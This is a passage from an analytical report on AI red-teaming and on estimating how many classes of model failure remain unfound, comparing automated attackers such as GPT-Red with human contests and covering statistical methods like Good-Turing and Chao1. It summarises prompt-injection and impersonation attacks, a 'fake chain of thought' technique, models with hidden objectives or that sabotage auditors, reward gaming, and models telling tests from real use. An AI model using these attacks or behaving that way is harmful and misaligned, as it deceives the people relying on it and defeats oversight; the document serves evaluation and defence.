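None of the contests has published how the number of distinct techniques changes with the number of participants, but a small study from January 2026 comes close to doing so for programs. In *Large Empirical Case Study*, Bhatt, Wood and colleagues (2026) adapted Go-Explore, an algorithm other researchers had developed for games. Go-Explore keeps an archive of the situations it has reached, returns to one it has rarely visited, and tries something new from there.

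The target was an agent running on GPT-4o-mini, with 12 simulated tools for handling files, email, web pages and commands. The experimenters planted malicious instructions in some of the files. A success counted as a verified attack only if the agent read a planted instruction and then immediately carried out a dangerous operation.

The experimenters ran up to 100 copies of the search for 60 seconds each. The copies differed only in their random seed, the number that determines a program's random choices. With 20 copies, the search found four types of attack. The other 80 copies added no new types, though the number of verified attacks grew from 10 to 54. (The paper is inconsistent about whether the 10 came from 20 copies or 50.) With a filter that blocked suspicious text, the search found only one type however many copies they ran, though the number of attacks reached 27.

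This is a clear example of a search that produces more and more cases of the same few failures. It's much weaker evidence about when other searches will run out of new ones, because the experiment left so little to discover. The types describe what the agent did, such as writing a file or reading a secret, not how the attack worked. The experimenters wrote the planted instructions themselves, so the program could only find different ways of leading the agent to them. Perhaps the search stopped at four types because there was hardly anything else to find. The paper's catalogue of verified attacks from its other experiments also has just four, although one of its tables lists a fifth.

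The target was also a single small model, and the results depended heavily on chance. With one version of the algorithm, the number of suspicious events ranged from 0 to 16 across five random seeds. Bhatt and colleagues report that 70% to 90% of such events across their experiments were false alarms.

They also tested whether varied searchers do better than one good searcher. An improved version of the program ran for 180 seconds and found five attacks, all of one type. Three simpler programs with different strategies ran for 60 seconds each and together found two attacks, each of a different type. Three copies of one simple program also found two types in the same total time. With so few attacks, the experiment can't show that the different strategies helped.

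### Rewarding variety

An attacking model trained only to succeed tends to repeat whatever works. In early experiments with a single target, Wallace and colleagues found that their attacking model often settled on a narrow class of strategies.

One remedy is to reward the attacking model for variety. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming* (Beutel, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI did this. The attacking model wrote a series of attacks, could see its earlier ones, and earned a reward for attacks that both succeeded and differed from them. A simpler version had scored well on the usual measures of diversity, but the researchers found that its attacks relied on a fairly small set of tactics. They therefore designed a new measure that focuses on an attack's style and tactics.

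Their observation is a reason to be cautious about diversity scores in general. In *Chasing Moving Targets*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained a model to attack and defend against itself, and report attacks that were 17.8% more diverse. They measured diversity with a program that compares the meanings of sentences. Like the novelty score in Walter's experiments with human testers, this measure can give a higher score to a new topic even if the technique is the same. MIT CSAIL reports that its researchers' method covered more inputs than other automated methods, but covering more inputs does not necessarily mean finding more failure classes.

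Another remedy is to vary the targets. Wallace and colleagues trained an early version of GPT-Red against nine models at once, then tried the attacks it had found for each model on the other eight. Many didn't transfer, which they take as evidence that GPT-Red had learned to look for weaknesses particular to each model. That is plausible, but an attack may also fail on another model because its wording suits only the first. In the experiment with 150 small models, the jailbreak that worked best differed even between models trained on the same data.

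Changing the target during the search may work better still. In self-play, the attacking model and its targets train at the same time. Each target learns to resist the attacks that work, so the attacking model gets less reward for repeating them. Wallace and colleagues saw the success rate dip whenever the targets had learned to resist one strategy, then recover as the attacking model found another. Each repair makes the remaining failures easier to see, as does removing the two most common classes of report in a contest.

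The best candidate for a new class of failure came from this kind of training. GPT-Red learned to plant text that resembles the target's own reasoning, so that the target treats the attacker's conclusion as one it has already reached. This attack, which OpenAI calls a "fake chain of thought", appeared only late in training, after simpler attacks such as telling the target to ignore its instructions. On a test of these attacks, GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%.

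Whether this is a new class of attack depends on how broadly classes are defined. Fake reasoning could be grouped with the fake developer instructions already common in contests, since both imitate a trusted source. But a developer who had dealt only with fake instructions might still have been exposed to fake reasoning, which is a good reason to count them separately. The discovery also didn't require a program, since another group of researchers found the same attack independently at about the same time.

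Other searches that reward variety have produced less novel attacks. Nasr and colleagues' evolutionary search sorted attacks by length and diversity and kept the best one in each category. It produced attacks in several languages, encodings and formats, but at a glance the researchers noticed no strategy that was completely new to the literature or the internet. These examples suggest that rewarding variety mostly produces new wordings and combinations, and that new classes of attack are more likely to appear when the old attacks stop working.

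### People and programs against 12 defences

Nasr and colleagues also made one of the few direct comparisons between automated search and a crowd. In October 2025 they published attacks on 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, most of which originally had reported attack success rates near zero. The researchers chose an automated method to suit each defence and got past most of them more than 90% of the time.

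The evolutionary search succeeded much more often when the attacking model knew how a defence worked. It initially succeeded 76% of the time on one model against MELON, a defence that runs an agent twice and compares its actions. When the attacking model had a full description of MELON, the success rate rose to 95%.

More than 500 people attacked some of the same defences in an online contest with $20,000 in prizes. Nasr and colleagues report that participants beat every scenario they faced, although a few entries in the paper's tables show a human success rate of 0.0%, perhaps because of rounding or a stricter definition of success. The table compares people with the evolutionary search on the 29 scenarios both attempted.

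| Searcher | Scenarios broken |
|---|---|
| All participants together | 100% |
| Best participant who tried all 29 | 75% |
| One run of the evolutionary search | 69% |
| The other two participants who tried all 29 | Less than 69% |

The best person beat the program by only about two scenarios, and the program beat the other two people. The crowd's size therefore explains much of its perfect score. Up to several hundred people tried each scenario and only one had to succeed, whereas the program had a single run.

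More runs might have closed much of the gap. If each additional run had a 30% chance of breaking any scenario the first run missed, ten more would break about 97% of them. Extra runs would not help with any scenarios that needed an idea the program could never produce. Nasr and colleagues expected several independent runs to do considerably better, but didn't test this on the 29 scenarios.

The contest also can't show whether people found more kinds of attack. Besides prizes for the highest scores, it paid $200 for the shortest successful attack on each challenge, and participants could take over that prize with a shorter one. That encouraged them to refine attacks that already worked. Nasr and colleagues saw no measurable difference between the types of attack that worked with and without defences that only add instructions to a prompt.

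### Automation on Crucible

Programs appear to do better than people on Crucible, a website where anyone can attack AI systems to extract hidden text. Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025), in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 people on 30 challenges between February 2024 and March 2025.

People who used any automation on a challenge solved it 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for those who worked only by hand. Automation was rare, with 347 cases of a person using it on a challenge. The success rate was 76.9% for people who relied on it entirely and 63.1% for those who combined it with manual work.

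Much of this advantage may come from making more attempts. Automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts, and manual sessions averaged 8.0. On the hardest challenge, only 0.03% of attempts succeeded. If every attempt had that chance of success, a session of eight attempts would succeed about once in 400 times, while a session of 472 would succeed about once in eight.

The effect of automation is hard to isolate, partly because of how Mulla and colleagues identified it. They first labelled sessions with more than 1,000 requests as automated and those with 10 or fewer as manual, then used other methods for less obvious cases. The comparison is therefore partly between long and short searches. People who can write an attack program may also be more skilled or more determined than those who can't.

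Manual solutions took a median of 1.5 minutes, compared with 11.6 for automated ones. But as Mulla and colleagues point out, someone who can solve a challenge in a few minutes has no reason to write a program for it, so people tend to automate the harder challenges.

Two of their examples suggest how the approaches differ. One program made 614 attempts, mostly variations on a database request, before a slightly misspelled version got through. One person needed only 12 attempts because they thought of presenting the request as a game. A program can explore an idea far more thoroughly than a person would, but it may only produce hundreds of versions of an idea that somebody had to supply.

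### GPT-Red and the human lead

By July 2026, a program had done much better than human attackers in a test by OpenAI. *GPT-Red* (2026), OpenAI's announcement of its attacking model, reports that the model broke 84% of scenarios in a replica of Gray Swan's prompt injection contest, compared with 13% for human testers. Both attacked GPT-5.1, and OpenAI had not used these scenarios to train GPT-Red.

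OpenAI used about as much computing power to train GPT-Red as it did for the final stage of training its recent production models. It had already used reinforcement learning to attack the agent in its Atlas browser in 2025, but it describes the amount of computation for GPT-Red as unprecedented for safety work.

The result reverses the earlier ranking for at least one task, writing a single piece of planted text to achieve a goal someone else chose. But the large gap doesn't show that GPT-Red would beat a whole crowd. The announcement gives the figures as shares of scenarios, while Wallace and colleagues describe the same comparison as average attack success rates. They also found that a single attack by GPT-5.5, written without any chance to test it, roughly matched the human figure. The 13% is therefore probably how often a typical human attack succeeds, not the share of scenarios that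 at least one person could break.

A crowd makes many attacks, so it can succeed on most scenarios even if most of its attacks fail. If each human attack had an independent 13% chance of success, 20 attacks on a scenario would have a 94% chance of including at least one success. GPT-Red's result is therefore compatible with the crowd's 100% in the comparison across 29 scenarios. Nobody seems to have published a test of GPT-Red against a crowd's combined results on the same scenarios.

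OpenAI also gave GPT-Red its goals, the place where it could plant text and a way to test attacks before submitting one. Human testers often have to work out for themselves what could go wrong. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that people may find scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red doesn't consider. GPT-Red has had less training on long conversations, images and jailbreaks. The Next Web's *OpenAI built an AI super-hacker to break its own models* reports that human testers still catch things it misses.

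GPT-Red can find severe failures in a working product. After practising on a simulation, it attacked an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth more than $100 for sale at the same price, and cancel another customer's order. The price change relied on a false claim that the message came from a trusted administrator. The effect was serious for the shop, but impersonating someone in authority is an old technique.

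A strong automated attacker is especially useful for checking whether old attacks are still a fair test. When OpenAI reran human attacks from the 2025 contest on GPT-5.6, none of them worked, though the grader wrongly marked one as a success. GPT-Red wrote new attacks for the same kind of scenario, and a few per cent of its attempts succeeded. A developer who only replayed the old attacks would have missed these remaining weaknesses.

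### Pooling the work of many auditing agents

In these comparisons, searchers mostly worked separately, and the researchers counted a task as broken if any of them succeeded. Anthropic tested a program that also combines searchers' findings. Its *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes an agent that investigates other models by talking to them, searching their training data and using tools to examine their internal activity.

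Anthropic gave the agent the exercise in which three of four human teams had found a model's hidden objective. The agent succeeded 13% of the time when working alone under realistic conditions. It often fixed on an early idea and spent the rest of the investigation on it. When Anthropic ran many investigations in parallel and had another program combine their findings, the success rate rose to 42%.

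This is the closest to a direct test of adding searchers, because the agents had the same task, tools and starting point. Each agent that starts again has a new chance to form a better first idea. If each investigation had an independent 13% chance of success, the chance of at least one correct answer would be 43% with four investigations and 75% with ten.

The pooling program had to tell the correct answer from the wrong ones, as someone must with a crowd of outside teams, and turn many reports into one conclusion. It may also have combined clues that no single agent had understood, such as two odd behaviors with the same underlying cause.

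Anthropic's summary doesn't show how much of the rise from 13% to 42% came from running more investigations and how much came from combining them. One useful comparison would be to pick the agents' most common answer, which would work if the wrong answers were all different but fail if most agents settled on the same wrong idea. Another would be to give one agent as much time as all the others together.

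The result also concerns a single hidden objective, and Anthropic had used the same exercise while developing the agent, which may have made the agent look better than it is. The result shows that more searchers can find one difficult failure more reliably, but not that they find more kinds of failure. Sheshadri and colleagues later tested investigating agents on 14 kinds of hidden behaviour and found that each tool's usefulness varied greatly with how they had trained the target.

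Anthropic built another agent to search more broadly. It held hundreds of conversations with each test model and found seven of ten behaviours that researchers had implanted. But it also produced many transcripts that might show a problem, and a person had to read them, which shifted much of the work to reviewers.

People may also be better at judging what the evidence means. In a separate test, Anthropic gave an auditor five models, three of which would openly sabotage its work. The automated agent alone identified one of the three. A human auditor with the agent's help identified all three and judged both harmless models more likely than not to be safe.

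## How to estimate what remains unfound

An organiser can estimate whether another tester is likely to find a new class of failure without knowing the whole participant curve. The best clue is the number of failure classes that have appeared only once or twice. If every class has appeared dozens of times, testers are unlikely to have missed a fairly common one. If many have appeared only once, there are probably others that testers have missed by chance.

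### Classes that appear once or twice

Take a contest with 1,000 successful attacks, which reviewers sort into 27 classes. Three classes appear once, two appear twice and the rest appear more often. (The contest published in March 2026 also listed 27 strategies, but these counts are invented.)

The Good-Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, gives the chance that the next success belongs to a new class:

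f₁/n = 3/1,000 = 0.3%

Here f₁ is the number of classes that appear once and n is the number of successes. This works because a success picked at random from the 1,000 can be treated as the last to arrive. It would then have been new only if its class appears once, which is true of three of the 1,000.

Another formula, Chao1, estimates how many classes are missing. With f₂ as the number of classes that appear twice, it gives

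f₁²/(2f₂) = 9/4 = 2.25

So at least two classes probably remain, even though the next success has only a 0.3% chance of revealing one. The organiser would need about 333 more successes, on average, to find a new class. At the March contest's 3.2% success rate, that would take about 10,000 attempts. A new tester who produced 20 successes would have about a 6% chance of adding a class.

Chao1 is a lower bound because classes differ in how rare they are. If a class turns up λ times on average in a sample of this size, its chances of appearing zero, one and two times are about e^(−λ), λe^(−λ) and λ²e^(−λ)/2. When every class has the same λ, the expected counts fit the formula exactly. When some classes are much rarer than others, the rarest are mostly missing from the sample and barely affect f₁ or f₂, so the formula underestimates how many classes remain unseen. An estimate of two is therefore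 compatible with Spring's view that the supply of flaws is practically endless.

Both estimates are unreliable when the counts are this small. Chao1 would fall from 2.25 to 0.67 if the next success repeated a class seen once so far, and rise to 4.5 if it repeated a class seen twice. A standard approximation puts the typical error of the Good-Turing estimate here at about 0.26 percentage points, almost as large as the estimate itself. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a formula that holds for any mix of classes, but its guarantee is far looser. With 1,000 successes, it guarantees only that the Good-Turing estimate is within about 16 percentage points of the truth, with 95% confidence.

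The Good-Turing estimate is slightly too high on average, which is safer than being too low. *An Upper Bound on the Probability* (2026) describes simulations with 20 bugs and 100 encounters. About 89% of the samples contained all 20 bugs, but the estimated chance of meeting a new one still averaged 0.6%.

### Splitting and merging classes

The estimates also depend on how reviewers sort the successes. The same 1,000 attacks could give any of these results:

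| How reviewers sort the attacks | Classes | Appear once | Appear twice | Chance the next is new | Minimum still missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 27 | 3 | 2 | 0.3% | 2.25 |
| Merge two of the classes that appear once | 26 | 1 | 3 | 0.1% | 0.17 |
| Put all three into larger classes | 24 | 0 | 2 | 0% | 0 |
| Split broad classes into variants | 60 | 20 | 10 | 2% | 20 |
| Treat every wording as a class | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 100% | 499,500 |

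(The last row uses f₁(f₁ − 1)/2, the usual substitute when no class appears twice.)

Merging just two classes reduces the estimate of what remains unfound almost to zero. The March contest used a short list of classes so broad that these formulas would probably have estimated that nothing was missing, whatever participants had found.

*Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) discusses the same choice for machine-learning systems in general, where the "species" are the situations a system encounters in use. Finer categories capture more of the differences that matter but leave fewer examples in each. A red-teaming organiser should choose categories that match possible repairs, and should do so before seeing the estimates.

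### What one more person would add

Testers often reuse a trick many times, so it can be better to count how many people found each class. If Q₁ classes were each found by exactly one of m participants, another similar participant will add about Q₁/m new classes on average. The reasoning is the same as for Good-Turing, but counts people instead of successes.

Four of the five widespread attack families in the March contest each had a single author. Dividing those four by the 464 participants gives an estimate of one new family for every 116 extra participants. That may be too optimistic, because the contest's grouping method favoured single-author families. The estimate also describes an average participant, and a recruit who worked as hard as the leading 50 would probably add more.

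### Comparing two teams

An organiser can also have two teams search the same system separately and see how much their findings overlap. Ecologists call this method capture-recapture because they count animals by marking one catch and checking how many marked animals appear in the next.

Say team A finds 20 classes, team B finds 15, and 12 of these are the same. Team B has found 60% of team A's classes. If the teams are independent, team B should also have found about 60% of all the classes, so the total is about 15/0.6 = 25. Between them the teams found 23, so about two remain unfound.

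Shared habits make this estimate too low. Suppose the system has 40 classes, 20 familiar and 20 unfamiliar, and each team has an 80% chance of finding any familiar class and a 10% chance of finding any unfamiliar one. On average, each team finds 18 classes and the two teams have 13 in common, so the estimated total is 18 × 18/13, or about 25. Together the teams have found 23, so about two again seem to remain, although 17 actually do.

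Red-teamers tend to share habits, which can increase the overlap between their findings and make the estimated total too low. *STAR* (2024) warns that people given an open-ended task may drift towards familiar or easily exploited weaknesses, especially if the rewards favour harms that are easy to identify. When both Cyber Command teams found nothing in the same target, comparing their results could not have revealed what they had missed. Assigning the teams different topics causes the opposite error, because it reduces the overlap and raises the estimated total.

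### Software testing as species discovery

In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) adapted ecologists' species estimates to fuzzing. Each input the fuzzer generates is like an animal in a sample. Its species is the path it takes through the program and whether it crashes the program.

In one example, Böhme ran the fuzzer AFL for a week on libjpeg-turbo, a widely used image library.

| | After 12 hours | After 24 hours |
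|---|---|---|
| Inputs generated | 63.6 million | 124.8 million |
| Paths that appeared once | 447 | 95 |
| Paths that appeared twice | 70 | 42 |
| Chance that the next input takes a new path | 7 in a million | 0.8 in a million |
| Estimated share of reachable paths found | 77.6% | 97.9% |

AFL never crashed the program. If Böhme had counted only crashes, f₁ would have been zero, giving an implausible risk estimate of zero. But an input that exposes a new vulnerability also belongs to a new species, so the chance of finding a new vulnerability can't be higher than the chance of finding any new species. Testers can estimate that upper limit from harmless behaviour.

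After a day, the bound was below one in a million for each input. This offers limited reassurance because AFL generated about 1.3 million inputs every 15 minutes.

The estimated share of paths was less reliable. At 12 hours it implied a total of about 6,400 paths, but after a week AFL had found 5,392 and the estimated total was 5,408. Chao1 is a lower bound only if the search method stays the same, and AFL changes what it tries as it learns, which may explain the early overestimate. Böhme's forecasts of how much code the fuzzer would reach were mostly within one percentage point, but one missed a sudden jump. Ten minutes into the run, AFL had covered 70.5% of the program's statements. The forecast for five minutes later was 71.7%, but the actual figure was 83.3%.

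A language model has no obvious equivalent of a program path. To use Böhme's bound, testers would have to sort every reply, including the harmless ones, into categories fine enough that any new kind of failure would fall into a new category.

### When to stop

An organiser who checks the estimate every day and stops the first time it looks good will tend to stop too early, because the estimate can look good by luck. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives a rule that remains valid however often the organiser checks.

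The rule works like a series of bets that the next session has less than a 10% chance of revealing a new kind of failure. In a simple version, a gambler starts with $1, and each session multiplies the money by 1.1 if it reveals no new kind of failure and by 0.1 if it does. Testing can stop when the gambler reaches $20. While the true chance is 10% or more, the gambler can't gain on average, so the probability of ever reaching $20 is at most 5%.

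If the gambler starts with $1, this takes 32 sessions in a row with no new kind of failure. But early discoveries would nearly bankrupt the gambler, who would then need much longer to recover. Li and colleagues therefore divide the money among many bets with different starting times and sizes.

They tested the rule on about 5,000 recorded sessions with coding agents, whose failures they had sorted into 538 categories. The rule needed an average of 3,045 sessions to show that the chance of a new category was below 10%. When a cheaper, less reliable program did most of the labelling, the rule needed only 896 carefully checked labels but 8,943 sessions. Up to one session in ten could still contain a new kind of failure, which would be far too many if the failures were severe. The guarantee holds only if test sessions resemble real use or differ from it in a known way.

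### Forecasting rare cases of a known failure

A developer may already know what a failure would look like but need to estimate how often it will occur among billions of requests. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for estimating this from a much smaller sample, even if the failure never happens in testing.

Testers can use a small set of test requests to forecast how a larger set would score. For each request, they estimate the probability p that the model's reply will show a given behaviour, then convert p into a score, −log(−log p). They fit a straight line relating the ten highest scores to the logarithm of the share of requests that score at least as high. Extending the line gives a forecast of the highest score in the larger set.

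Jones and colleagues forecast risks for up to 1,000 times as many requests as they tested. In their main tests on dangerous chemical and biological information, they used 100 to 1,000 requests to predict how likely the riskiest of 10,000 to 90,000 requests was to elicit it. The forecast probability was within a factor of ten of the true one 72% of the time. However, the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very wrong. Most of these tests measured the probability of a specific sentence or keyword, because sampling thousands of full replies to each request would have taken a lot of computation.

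They also used forecasts to choose which of two attacking models to run on a fixed budget. With the forecasts, they chose the better model 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the model that won more often.

The method can fail if the sample lacks a rare kind of request. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tried it on real user prompts marked as toxic, to forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all 11 models. Schwarzer and Niekum propose training models so that their worst failures are easier to forecast. In two artificial settings, this training reduced the squared error by factors of 14 to 60, but it changes the model being measured.

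Other researchers have reduced the computation needed to measure the probabilities. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sample from a deliberately unsafe version of a model, then weight each reply by how likely the original model would have been to produce it. This needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than testing the original directly, but it requires the model's weights. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, avoid the unsafe version by devoting more of the sampling to unfinished replies that seem to be heading towards a failure.

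Angell and colleagues also found that innocent rewording of a request could change the risk of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading xenophobia, a paraphrase raised the estimated risk from about one in a million to 19%. An accurate estimate for one wording may therefore be a poor guide to the risk for another.

Automated attackers often find severe failures by concentrating on promising prompts, but their success rates don't show how common those failures are in ordinary use. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that searches in stages and tracks the probability of reaching each one. If one prompt in ten passes the first threshold of severity, and one in ten of those passes the next, then one in 100 passes both. The program needed as few as 200 tests to find extremely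 long replies and estimate their probability. Because it drew prompts from an artificial distribution, the results are useful for comparing models but don't predict how often users will see the behaviour.

OpenAI has used real conversations instead. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took the beginnings of past ChatGPT conversations and had a new model write the next reply. The predicted rates of misbehaviour were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates after release. But for GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming the previous model's rates would continue. The worst forecast, for "calculator hacking" (a way of gaming the training reward), was 21 times too low. Most of the large errors came from differences between the simulation and the real product.

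### How testers and attackers break the assumptions

Good-Turing and Chao1 assume that successes are independent draws and that the search does not change. In a contest, the person who finds a new trick may use it on 20 tasks or tell other participants. A class that only one person could have discovered then appears many times. This lowers f₁, the number of classes seen exactly once, and the organiser may wrongly conclude that little is left to find.

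Prizes can cause the opposite error. If a bug bounty records only the first report of each class, every class appears once, and the estimated chance that the next report will show a new class is 100%. To avoid this, the organiser has to record duplicates too, even if nobody gets paid for them.

Testers can also start finding new failures after a search seemed finished if they try a new method, as the experts who broke Anthropic's two-stage system did, or if they test a new version of the model.

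Attackers may also have better methods than the testers. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) limits its guarantee to an attacker with similar or fewer resources and a fuzzer no more efficient than the tester's. A real attacker may have a better tool, concentrate on one weakness for months, or start from the contest's published results. The 0.3% in the first example doesn't apply to such an attacker.

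### When nobody finds anything

If n independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how often a model with a given rate of harmful replies would pass a test without producing any:

| True rate of harmful replies | 520 prompts | 10,000 prompts | 100,000 prompts |
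|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | Almost 0% | Almost 0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | Almost 0% | Almost 0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 36.8% | Almost 0% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

A test that finds no failures is good evidence against common failures but poor evidence against rare ones. A model that fails once in 100,000 replies will probably pass a test of 10,000 prompts, but it will fail about 10,000 times in a billion replies.

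Counting attempts can make the evidence look stronger than it is. Kaur argues that an expert who sends 100 messages, each based on the last reply, has run one trial, not 100. The strength of the evidence from a failed campaign depends on how often the same campaign would break unsafe models and acceptable ones. If it would break 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones, its failure cuts the odds that this model is unsafe by a factor of nine. If it would instead break 85% of acceptable models, the factor is only 1.5.

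An organiser can measure part of what testers miss by first trying them on a model known to have the weakness. Kaur reports that almost no laboratory publishes results from such trials. Even after a trial, the target model might behave better during the test than in use, and Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish testing from use.

### A design for measuring discovery

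A contest could directly measure the value of extra testers at little added cost. For the first week, participants would work separately on one fixed version of the model and agree not to share techniques. The organiser would log every attempt, including failures and duplicates, along with who made it.

Reviewers would then sort the successes without knowing who found them or when. Otherwise, they may be quicker to call a famous tester's finding new or a late report a duplicate. Two reviewers should sort the same findings independently, at several levels of detail. If they disagree about which classes appear only once, the organiser should calculate the estimates using each reviewer's classification.

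Next, the analyst would plot the participant curve, averaged over perhaps 1,000 random orders of participants, and a second curve of distinct classes against attempts. Both are needed to separate the effect of adding people from the effect of adding attempts. If 100 people who make 100 attempts each find 20 classes, while ten people who make 1,000 attempts each find 14, the extra people have contributed variety as well as work. If both groups find 14, the organiser could get the same result by paying fewer people to make more attempts each.

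The last step is to test whether the estimates can predict new findings. The analyst would use a random half of the participants to forecast how many new classes the other half found, and compare the forecast with the actual number. Going from half the participants to all of them doubles the sample, which is about as far as ecologists normally recommend extrapolating. *The Architecture of Errors* (2026) points out that existing lists of language model errors give only final counts, and that nobody has yet measured how the number of error types grows with sample size. If the forecast fails even for people from the same contest, the organiser shouldn't rely on it to decide whether to recruit a thousand more.
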